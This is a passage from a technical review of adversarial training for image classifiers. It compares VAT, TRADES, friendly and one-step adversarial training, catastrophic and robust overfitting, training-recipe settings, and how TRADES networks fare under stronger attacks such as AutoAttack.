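Miyato and colleagues chose ε by accuracy on clean validation images. On MNIST with all the labels, the best value was 2.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 length of 2.0 is about 0.07 per pixel when spread evenly, and it is well below the maximum of 8.4 that the TRADES budget allows on MNIST.

In another experiment, networks were trained with VAT on SVHN and CIFAR-10, using few labels and a range of perturbation budgets. With a small budget, a person could hardly distinguish the perturbed images that the trained networks produced from the originals. With the budget that gave the best validation accuracy, the CIFAR-10 images were "on the verge of total corruption". Budgets larger than this made the penalty too strong, because it then smoothed the network's predictions over images unlike any real photograph.

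A defence against attackers needs a different kind of perturbation budget. It must be small enough to leave the true label unchanged, and researchers must fix it in advance so that they can compare defences.

#### Why one iteration is enough

With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, VAT's test error was 14.18% for K = 1, 14.19% for K = 2 and 14.25% for K = 4. These differences are well below the standard deviations between runs (0.16 to 0.38 points), so the extra computation for larger K brought no measurable benefit.

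This is partly because H, the matrix of second derivatives that power iteration uses, has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues when there are ten classes. The first multiplication therefore removes the random starting vector's components in at least 3,063 of the 3,072 directions. Further iterations only adjust the vector within the remaining nine.

One iteration can do well even if the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, isn't much larger than the second, λ₂. Suppose only these two eigenvalues matter, λ₁ is twice λ₂, and the starting vector has equal components along both eigenvectors. After one iteration the components are in the ratio 2 to 1. Leaving out the factor ½ε², the quadratic penalty is

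(4λ₁ + λ₂) / 5 = 0.9λ₁

which is 90% of its maximum. A second iteration raises it to 97%. If λ₁ is ten times λ₂, the first iteration already reaches 99%.

These results don't show that one iteration finds the worst perturbation. More iterations only solve the quadratic approximation more exactly, and that approximation may be inaccurate when the budget is large enough to nearly destroy the image. The experiment also measured only clean error, so it doesn't show how the networks would perform under attack.

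Miyato and colleagues tested robustness in a separate experiment. They trained one CIFAR-10 network with VAT and one without, used VAT's search to perturb images on each, and tested both networks on all the perturbed images. When the perturbations were almost large enough to stop a person from identifying the image, the VAT network made far fewer errors, whichever network the perturbations came from. But the attack used the same kind of search as VAT training, and an attacker who knows the true label and takes many steps could do considerably better.

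### Larger training budgets

Adversarial training can use a larger perturbation budget than the test does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, varied the training budget of PGD adversarial training from 0.03 to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.01 to 0.06 on SVHN, and tested with budgets of 8/255 and 4/255 respectively. As the training budget grew, robust accuracy rose slightly, then dropped sharply once the budget passed about 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on SVHN, about twice the test budget in each case.

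Each search took ten steps of ε/10, so it could reach the limit from the clean image only if the gradient never changed sign. Many perturbations were therefore probably smaller than the stated budget, and a search with larger steps might fail earlier.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to what they call cross-over mixture. With a large budget, the search pushes many images across the decision boundary and far into another class's region. The network then has to give nearby points different labels. To illustrate this, they trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the outputs of one of its inner layers. The clean images formed two separate groups, but after a 20-step PGD search the groups overlapped heavily.

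#### Friendly adversarial training

Their remedy, friendly adversarial training, ends the search soon after it succeeds:

1. Before each step, check whether the network still gives the image its true label.
2. If it does, take another step, up to a maximum of K.
3. Once the network misclassifies the image, take at most τ more steps and stop.

With τ = 0, the perturbed image ends just beyond the decision boundary, and with τ = K, the method is ordinary PGD adversarial training. As τ increased from 0 to 10 in tests, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy stopped improving after about τ = 2. Stopping early also saves computation, though the saving shrinks during training because a more robust network takes more steps to fool.

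The friendly version of TRADES still searches for a large KL divergence, but it needs the true label to decide when to stop. Early in training, when τ is 0, no search takes place on images that the network already misclassifies, so the penalty on them is practically zero. The network can therefore correct these mistakes without the ordinary TRADES penalty holding it back. The method raises τ by one at epochs 30, 50 and 70, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

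The table gives results for WideResNet-34-10, a large network, on CIFAR-10 with a test budget of 0.031. The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack here is a version of PGD whose loss compares the true class's score with the highest score among the other classes.

| Training | Training budget | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 1 | 0.031 | 88.64% | 49.14% | not reported |
| Friendly TRADES, β = 1 | 8/255 | 89.94% | 49.70% | 49.35% |
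| TRADES, β = 6 | 0.031 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| Friendly TRADES, β = 6 | 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| Friendly TRADES, β = 6 | 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |

With β = 6 and about the same budget, stopping early raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered robust accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.6 points. Doubling the training budget then lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points and raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points under PGD-20 but by less than 0.1 under C&W, so most of the gain was specific to the kind of attack used in training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their budget sweep, where networks trained with budgets above 0.075 did badly against C&W even when they still resisted PGD.

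The comparison may not isolate the effect of stopping early, because the friendly algorithm, as printed, computes the cross-entropy on the perturbed images, while TRADES computes it on the clean ones. The results also date from 2020 and don't include AutoAttack.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues repeated the budget sweep for TRADES with β = 6, using both 10 and 20 steps, and concluded that stopping early makes larger training budgets usable there too. They also concluded that a network can be robust without losing clean accuracy, but their table doesn't support this. Its best clean accuracy is 89.94%, while Zhang and colleagues had reached 95.29% with ordinary training of the same architecture.

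### One-step training

Reducing K to 1 would remove most of the extra computation in adversarial training. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty fast methods, nearly all of them one-step, with multi-step PGD adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-18 on the same schedule with every method and used no extra data. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs with a budget of 8/255.

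| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 minutes |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 minutes |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 49 minutes |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 minutes |

NuAT came within 0.4 points of multi-step training in less than half the time. Like TRADES, it penalises the difference between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. LIET removes information about the label during training. Pan and Yao concluded that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, these methods surpass only PGD training without weight averaging, which had 44.33% robust accuracy. The fast methods all used averaging. The benchmark didn't include TRADES.

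One-step methods are also less reliable. The standard deviation of robust accuracy between runs was 5.3 points for FGSM from a random start, compared with 0.15 for multi-step training with averaged weights. NuAT, another one-step method, did well on CIFAR-10 but reached only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where multi-step training reached 26.90%.

#### Catastrophic overfitting, batch by batch

The main danger in one-step training is catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports a run of FGSM training on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. When the run was repeated with more frequent measurements, most of the fall took about 75 batches.

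The usual training measurements did not show the loss of robustness. In another run, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% over 100 batches while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under a weaker, three-step PGD attack rose to 86% as the network lost its robustness. This attack failed because its three steps of 2/255 could cover only 6/255 of the 8/255 budget and the network's gradients had become misleading.

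The rise in clean accuracy also matters for VAT, which usually takes one step. A network can lose its robustness in this way and still have a low clean error, so the experiment with K = 1, 2 and 4 doesn't rule out this loss.

A more useful warning sign is the angle between the one-step perturbation and the multi-step one. The cosine of this angle, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found a similar sign in the angle between the loss gradients before and after the perturbation, which takes very little compute. In their run, this angle began to change about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. The KL divergence from TRADES, which they also tracked, changed later.

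#### Fixed steps and adaptive steps

Teymourian and colleagues attribute the failure to the fixed step length. They took a network that had collapsed during FGSM training at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of many lengths. Accuracy stayed high for some lengths, such as 6/255, but dropped sharply for others, such as 2/255. The network had learned to resist perturbations at certain distances from the image but not at those in between, which they call epsilon overfitting. A multi-step attack finds the errors because it reaches the points in between.

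*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes catastrophic overfitting to a lack of variety in perturbation directions. The evidence is indirect. FGSM perturbations within a class were less similar to each other than PGD perturbations were, so the argument relies on the network's predictions, which were more consistent within a class for FGSM. In the paper's experiments, an L2 penalty on the weights didn't prevent catastrophic overfitting, and limiting the size of the weights only partly prevented it.

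SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adapts the step length to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the loss gradient at the starting point, p its sign and c the curvature of the loss along p. After a step of length s, the loss has changed by approximately

s‖g‖₁ + ½s²c

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. If c is negative, the loss rises at first and then falls, with its peak at s = −‖g‖₁/c. The gradient g′ at a perturbed image a distance α₀ away gives an estimate of c, because p·g′ ≈ ‖g‖₁ + α₀c. With v = p·g′/‖g‖₁, the share of the slope that remains after the step, the best step is

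s = α₀ / (1 − v)

With α₀ = 0.02, a slope that falls by half gives a step of 0.04. If the slope doesn't fall, the method uses its maximum step of 2ε, about 0.063. The weight update already requires backpropagation through the perturbed image, so g′ takes almost no extra computation. SORA uses a running average of v from earlier batches and gives each pixel a step of random length between zero and s.

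The method doesn't project the perturbation back into the budget, so with a random start of up to ε and a step of up to 2ε, a pixel can move by as much as 3ε in training. The average step is half the maximum, so the average movement along the gradient's sign is at most ε.

SORA helped most on PathMNIST, the set of tissue images. It reached 35.54% under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM and AAER, two other one-step methods, stayed below 2%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its lead over AAER was much smaller, 18.56% to 17.18%. The other methods used their best published settings, which may not suit tissue images. But Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings and found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and standard datasets such as CIFAR-10.

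On PathMNIST, removing SORA's adaptive step length lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing only the random variation between pixels lowered it to 45.35%. The benefit therefore came mainly from adapting the length, and random variation mattered little when the length was adaptive. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step for almost all of training, so it adapted the length very little.

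#### Resetting the weights

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* proposes a different remedy, based on a running average of the network's weights. During the collapse of FGSM training, a network with the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but about 70% of the robustness was lost. Minimizing the training loss therefore put little pressure on the weights to move back.

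The method resets the weights to their average when PGD accuracy on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best value. This drop never exceeded 6.5 points in healthy runs and was at least 9.6 points at the start of a collapse. The threshold has to be precise: in one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%, but with a threshold of 10 points the method detected the collapse one epoch later, when the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.94%.

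The reset doesn't work with plain FGSM training, because the average eventually collapses too. It does work with a TRADES-like loss that adds the cross-entropy on clean images to penalties on the difference between the clean and perturbed logits. When the penalty compared the perturbed image with the search's random starting point instead of the clean image, the network developed gradient masking and lost its robustness.

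Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of four runs with resets did. Those four runs averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as the 50.49% from multi-step training. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for multi-step training. On CIFAR-100, the method reached 27.15%, slightly more than the 26.90% from multi-step training.

The evidence for the reset itself is weaker than these averages suggest. Only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs triggered it, and no run on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet did, so the results on those two datasets come from the loss alone. Four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. In one other run, the network lost its robustness on test images while its PGD accuracy on validation images stayed high, a failure that the reset cannot detect.

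## Experiments on the regularisation weight and the training recipe

A robustness test fixes the perturbation budget in advance, so the main setting left to choose in TRADES is β, the weight on its penalty. Settings outside the loss, such as when training stops, can change robust accuracy as much as β does.

### The TRADES weight

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and measured robust accuracy under PGD-20 with a budget of 0.031. The table shows results for eight of these values. The last column gives the clean accuracy lost for each point of robust accuracy gained relative to the row above.

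| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean points lost per robust point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 0.97 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 3.0 |

As β increases from 0.1 to 1, clean accuracy falls by about a quarter of a percentage point for each point of robust accuracy gained. From β = 4 to β = 5, it falls by three points for each point gained. This last figure is rough, because robust accuracy rose by only 0.39 points and the reported uncertainties of the two results are 0.19 and 0.33.

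Whether a higher β improves average accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. If a share q of the inputs comes from an attacker, average accuracy is (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy. An increase in β that loses c points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained therefore improves the average only if q is greater than c/(1 + c). Raising β from 1 to 2 improves it if attackers supply more than a third of the inputs, and raising β from 4 to 5 does so only if they supply more than three quarters.

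On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%, a loss of about 0.05 points of clean accuracy per point of robust accuracy gained. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the loss was small because MNIST is an easier task.

The sweep stops at 5, so it doesn't include β = 6, the value that became the default. For their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues set β to 1 or 6, without explaining the choice of 6. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, β = 6 gave their best CIFAR-10 result, 56.61% under PGD-20, and later researchers probably kept the value so they could compare their own results with that result.

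The amount of clean accuracy lost for each point of robust accuracy gained also depends on the network and the rest of the training. Raising β from 1 to 6 on the WideResNet lowered clean accuracy by 0.50 points per robust point gained, while raising it from 1 to 5 on the ResNet-18 lowered it by 0.89. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yang and colleagues, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by only half a point and raised robust accuracy by nearly five points.

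Comparing a new method with TRADES at a single β can therefore mislead. With β = 2, TRADES reaches 85.2% clean and 48.2% robust accuracy. A new method with the same results would be no improvement on TRADES, but compared with the ResNet-18 at β = 5, it would gain 3.5 points of clean accuracy and lose only 2.4 points of robust accuracy. To show an improvement, the new method would need higher robust accuracy than a TRADES network with the same clean accuracy.

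### The VAT weight

Miyato and colleagues advise fixing α at 1 and tuning only ε. They based this advice on a search on MNIST, in which they varied α with ε fixed at 1, 2 and 3, and α = 1 gave the best accuracy on validation images.

Fixing α and tuning only the budget ε loses nothing when ε is small, because the strength of the penalty then depends only on αε². For large budgets, Miyato and colleagues advise searching over α and ε together. Their best budget on CIFAR-10 was large, so a different α might have improved their results there.

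### Robust overfitting and early stopping

In ordinary training, more epochs seldom do much harm to accuracy on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training they can reduce robust accuracy. They ran PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction and then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on perturbed training images kept falling.

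They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it is gradual and also affects multi-step training. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255 (4/255 on ImageNet).

| Dataset | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
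| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% |

TRADES also overfits. When Rice and colleagues ran the released code for a full training schedule, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4% at the end. The original TRADES result avoided this drop because the code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. Choosing that epoch on the test images would bias the result, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to choose it. The ResNet-18 weights chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, almost the same as the 53.3% reached by the epoch that did best on those images.

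No other remedy worked better on its own. The ResNet-18 ended training with 44.8% robust accuracy with the best weight decay, 51.2% with cutout, which hides a random patch of each image, and 50.9% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Lowering the learning rate more gradually gave smoother curves but a lower peak. Wider networks reached higher peaks but still overfitted.

With early stopping, PGD adversarial training reached 57.7% robust accuracy on a WideResNet-28-10 under the attack Zhang and colleagues had used, slightly more than the 56.6% they reported for TRADES. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains of nearly all recent improvements to adversarial training, including TRADES. But the two networks also differed in weight decay, and all the measurements used PGD, not AutoAttack.

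### Weight decay and other overlooked settings

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) listed the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 published methods and found little agreement. Training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs, batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 images, and weight decay was 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005. These differences could easily hide the effect of a new method or be mistaken for it.

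Each experiment changed one setting in a baseline recipe of PGD adversarial training with a weight decay of 0.0005. The table gives results for a WideResNet-34-10. The baseline had 86.07% clean accuracy and 52.19% accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Change | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Change under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% | −3.47 |
| Weight decay of 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% | −5.76 |
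| Adam optimiser instead of gradient descent with momentum | 81.00% | 46.52% | −5.67 |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 86.09% | 53.00% | +0.81 |
| Running averages in batch normalisation during the search | 87.38% | 51.93% | −0.26 |
| Ending the search soon after it succeeds | 88.29% | 50.19% | −2.00 |
| Raising the learning rate gradually over ten epochs | 86.35% | 51.96% | −0.23 |

Weight decay had almost no effect on clean accuracy but a large effect on robustness, so a researcher who tuned it on clean images would miss the effect on robustness. A smaller value made the network learn faster and overfit sooner. Overfitting does not fully explain the lower robustness, because networks with less weight decay were still less robust when Pang, Yang and colleagues lowered the learning rate earlier, just before overfitting began. Gowal and colleagues also found 0.0005 to be the best value, and removing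 weight decay reduced robustness by 5.06 points.

Label smoothing moves some of the probability in a training label from the correct class to the other classes. Pang, Yang and colleagues found that moderate smoothing raised robust accuracy by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, but Gowal and colleagues found no clear pattern.

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and variance. During the search for a perturbation, the network can take these statistics from the current batch or from running averages. Running averages, which the TRADES code uses, raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points on six architectures and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points.

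Ending the search for adversarial examples early, as friendly adversarial training does, raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.0 points, so it exchanged robustness for clean accuracy without improving the trade-off between them.

The same change in weight decay also helps TRADES, whose code used 0.0002. Raising it to 0.0005 increased AutoAttack accuracy by 2.0 to 3.8 points in six comparisons on two sizes of WideResNet. *Bag of Tricks for AT*, the code page of Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), lists the original TRADES network at 53.04% and their retrained one at 54.64%, with slightly higher clean accuracy.

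### Averaging and perturbing the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and moves it slightly towards the current weights θ after every update:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

The copy does not affect training but replaces θ at test time. With τ = 0.9975, it is mostly an average of θ over about the last 400 updates.

Gowal and colleagues tested weight averaging on PGD adversarial training with a WideResNet-28-10. Robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 52.31% at τ = 0.9975 but did not rise at τ = 0.95, which averages over only about 20 updates. Averaging also kept robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the choice of stopping point mattered less.

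The gain was much larger in Pan and Yao's benchmark, at about six points. One possible reason is that Gowal and colleagues had already stopped training early, which left less overfitting for the average to correct.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) applies the idea of adversarial training to the weights themselves. The algorithm in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) works as follows:

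1. Find an adversarial perturbation for each image in the batch.
2. Find a small change v to the weights that increases the loss on the perturbed images. A setting γ limits the length of v relative to the length of the weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the changed weights, θ + v.
4. Use this gradient to update the weights, and remove v.

*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) describes the TRADES version, where v increases the whole TRADES loss and the limit applies to each layer separately. If a layer's weights have length 5 and γ is 0.01, the change to that layer can have length at most 0.05. Finding v in one step adds about two backpropagations to the twelve that TRADES needs for each update.

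Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Such weights tend to do better on new images, which is also the usual explanation for why weight averaging works. Gowal and colleagues cite a robust accuracy of 56.17% under AutoAttack for AWP without extra data. This is about two points above the retrained TRADES networks of Pang, Yang and colleagues, though differences in other settings may explain part of the gap. Gowal and colleagues suspected that averaging might already give a similar benefit, so combining the two methods may gain less than the sum of their separate improvements.

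#### Activation functions

Each unit in a network applies an activation function to its input. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and has a sharp corner at zero. SiLU, x/(1 + exp(−x)), and Softplus, log(1 + exp(x)), are smooth. A smooth function might provide more useful gradients for finding perturbations.

In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, SiLU raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 51.40%, but Softplus lowered it slightly, to 50.61%, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the gain. Pang, Yang and colleagues found that the benefit depended on network size. With TRADES, Softplus raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.96% to 50.35% on a ResNet-18, but only from 53.80% to 53.88% on a WideResNet-34-10.

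### TRADES and PGD adversarial training after tuning

The claim that PGD adversarial training matches TRADES came from a comparison in which the PGD network had the better weight decay, 0.0005 against 0.0002 for TRADES. All the networks in the table used a weight decay of 0.0005, ReLU activations and some form of early stopping. Gowal and colleagues evaluated their networks with the main parts of AutoAttack and another attack, while Pang, Yang and colleagues used AutoAttack alone.

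| Study and network | PGD training: clean / robust | TRADES: clean / robust | Robust lead of TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 84.85% / 50.80% | 82.74% / 51.91% | 1.11 |
| Pang, Yang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 83.48% / 48.75% | 81.45% / 49.06% | 0.31 |
| Pang, Yang and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.38% / 51.93% | 85.48% / 53.80% | 1.87 |
| Pang, Yang and colleagues, WideResNet-34-20 | 87.62% / 53.14% | 86.43% / 54.39% | 1.25 |

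TRADES was more robust in all four comparisons. Its lead on the ResNet-18 is small enough to be chance, but its leads on the larger networks are too large for that. When Gowal and colleagues trained their PGD baseline ten times, its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points.

Giving each method its own best settings narrows the gap. On the WideResNet-34-10, label smoothing and Softplus raised PGD adversarial training to 53.01%, 0.9 points below the best TRADES result of 53.88%. Pang, Yang and colleagues did not report label smoothing for TRADES, so TRADES may also have had room to improve.

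Gowal and colleagues also tried slightly larger perturbation budgets during training. PGD adversarial training reached 51.81% with a budget of 9.6/255, and they concluded that it could close the gap to TRADES. However, this comparison tunes the budget for PGD training but not for TRADES. With a budget of 8.8/255, TRADES reached 52.80% and again led by about one point.

TRADES also improved when Gowal and colleagues replaced the KL divergence in its search with cross-entropy on the true label, leaving the loss for the weight update unchanged. Robust accuracy rose from 51.91% to 52.76%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. A search without the label can push an image further towards its correct class, which is consistent with these gains. The opposite change, using KL divergence in the search for PGD adversarial training, raised clean accuracy to 88.21% but lowered robust accuracy to 48.53%.

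However, TRADES had lower clean accuracy in every row of the table, by 1.2 to 2.1 points. In the β sweep, raising β from 2 to 3 produced a similar exchange, lowering clean accuracy by 1.4 points and raising robust accuracy by 1.45. TRADES may therefore lead largely because it sits at a different point on the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, not because it improves that trade-off. These comparisons can't confirm or rule this out because they don't match the two methods on clean accuracy.

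### The usual recipe and the spread between runs

Pang, Yang and colleagues recommended a recipe for CIFAR-10 that is still close to common practice. A typical paper from 2025 or 2026 uses the following settings:

- **Perturbations:** an L∞ budget of 8/255 and ten inner steps of 2/255.
- **Loss:** β = 6 for TRADES.
- **Optimiser:** gradient descent with momentum, batches of 128 images and a weight decay of 0.0005.
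- **Schedule:** 100 to 200 epochs, with an initial learning rate of 0.1 and sharp reductions late in training.
- **Final weights:** those with the best robust accuracy under PGD, or a running average.
- **Test:** AutoAttack, usually on a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet.

Small improvements to the training recipe add up. Gowal and colleagues combined TRADES with weight averaging, SiLU and larger batches, and reached 56.86% accuracy under AutoAttack on a WideResNet-34-20. Pang, Yang and colleagues had reached 54.39% with a retrained TRADES network of the same size. Increasing the network from 186 million to 267 million weights added only another 0.34 points.

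Repeated runs of the same recipe usually give similar robust accuracy. Five TRADES runs by Pang, Yang and colleagues averaged 53.94% at a budget of 8/255, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, and 54.28% at a budget of 0.031, with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. The 54.64% on their code page thus comes from a slightly lucky run. Clean accuracy can vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.20 points over the ten PGD runs of Gowal and colleagues. Choosing the final weights by PGD accuracy is also risky with TRADES, because some runs become unstable and their PGD accuracy then overstates their robustness.

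The training schedule affects robust accuracy more than the random seed does. When Gowal and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve instead of in two steps, robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 47.49%. Training for 50 epochs instead of 200 gave 47.25%, and training for 400 gave 50.16%. A close copy of a published recipe can also give a different result. Pang, Yang and colleagues retrained TRADES with its original weight decay but their own schedule and got 51.85%, 1.2 points below the original network.

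Differences this large match many of the gains that papers report for new methods. The TRADES ResNet-18 in Wang and Liu's 2025 comparison had 47.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.4 points less than the one Pang, Yang and colleagues trained in 2020.

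## How the trained networks hold up under stronger attacks

Attacks have improved since the first tests of TRADES and VAT. The main TRADES network from 2019 is a good test case because researchers have attacked the same released weights for years.

### The original TRADES results

Zhang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with PGD at a budget of 0.031. The table compares the results with those of PGD adversarial training.

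| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% | not reported |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 48.90% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 56.43% |

On CIFAR-10, TRADES with β = 6 had 9.6 points higher robust accuracy than PGD adversarial training and 2.4 points lower clean accuracy. Much of the robustness gain came from the training recipe, since the gap was less than two points in later comparisons with matched settings. On MNIST, the two methods were practically equal under 40-step PGD, at 96.07% for TRADES and 96.01% for PGD adversarial training.

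The black-box tests used perturbations computed on a different network. On CIFAR-10, TRADES had 87.60% accuracy against perturbations from an ordinarily trained network, and PGD adversarial training had 84.39%. When Zhang and colleagues attacked each robust network with perturbations computed on the other, accuracy was 70.14% for TRADES and 66.00% for PGD adversarial training.

TRADES's leads in the black-box tests come mostly from its higher clean accuracy. The TRADES network, trained with β = 1, started at 88.64%, while the PGD-trained network started at 85.49%. The first attack lowered each network's accuracy by about one point. The second lowered it by 18.5 points for TRADES and 19.5 for PGD adversarial training. White-box PGD lowered the TRADES network's accuracy to 49.14%, so it was much stronger than either black-box attack, as expected when a network's gradients are informative.

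TRADES also won the robust model track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which used Tiny ImageNet and drew 1,995 submissions. Each network returned only a predicted label and faced the five best entries from the untargeted attack track. The score was the average L2 length of the smallest perturbation that caused an error, and the average for TRADES was 11.41% longer than the runner-up's. Perturbations computed on a TRADES network also won the track for targeted attacks, which are meant to produce a particular wrong label.

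### VAT under its own attack

Miyato and colleagues tested two networks on perturbed CIFAR-10 images, one trained with VAT and one without. When the images were still just recognisable, the VAT network made far fewer errors, whichever network was used to perturb them. At larger perturbation sizes, the VAT network changed its predictions more often than the other network did. Miyato and colleagues considered this more natural, because the images no longer clearly showed the original object.

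This test does not establish worst-case robustness, because VAT's search doesn't use the true label and can move in the wrong direction. For the logistic classifier from the earlier sections, with weights (3, 4) and an L2 budget of 0.1, the search changes the logit by 0.5, and the random starting vector determines whether it goes up or down. A positive input with a logit of 0.4 could therefore end up at 0.9 or at −0.1, which is an error. If 40% of the inputs were this close to the boundary and the classifier made no clean errors, the search would find only half of the possible errors, and the measured robust accuracy would be about 80% instead of the true 60%.

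The search also can't adjust its direction between steps, as PGD does. Perturbations from a second network help only a little, because the same search produced them.

### From 56.61% to 53.08%

Zhang and colleagues released the weights of their β = 6 network and invited others to attack it. The table combines their results with those of Croce and Hein. Each row adds one change to the attack.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Change from the row above |
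|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 56.61% | |
| PGD-1,000 | 56.43% | More steps |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 55.28% | Step size adapts |
| Auto-PGD, DLR loss | 54.04% | Different loss |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | 53.10% | Tries each wrong class in turn |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% | Combines four attacks |

Running PGD for fifty times as many steps lowered robust accuracy by only 0.18 points, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. With a fixed step size, PGD soon stops making progress. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point.

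The loss matters as well. Cross-entropy pushes up all the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities, although an attacker needs only one of them to overtake the correct class. Its gradient also vanishes when the network is very confident. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids both problems:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct. The DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves the prediction and the DLR loss unchanged, but it raises the probability of the correct class from 0.87 to 0.999999998. In 32-bit arithmetic, that probability rounds to 1, so the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero.

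The targeted version optimizes toward one wrong class at a time and tries all nine on CIFAR-10. This finds errors that an attack misses when it optimizes toward the most likely wrong class and gets stuck.

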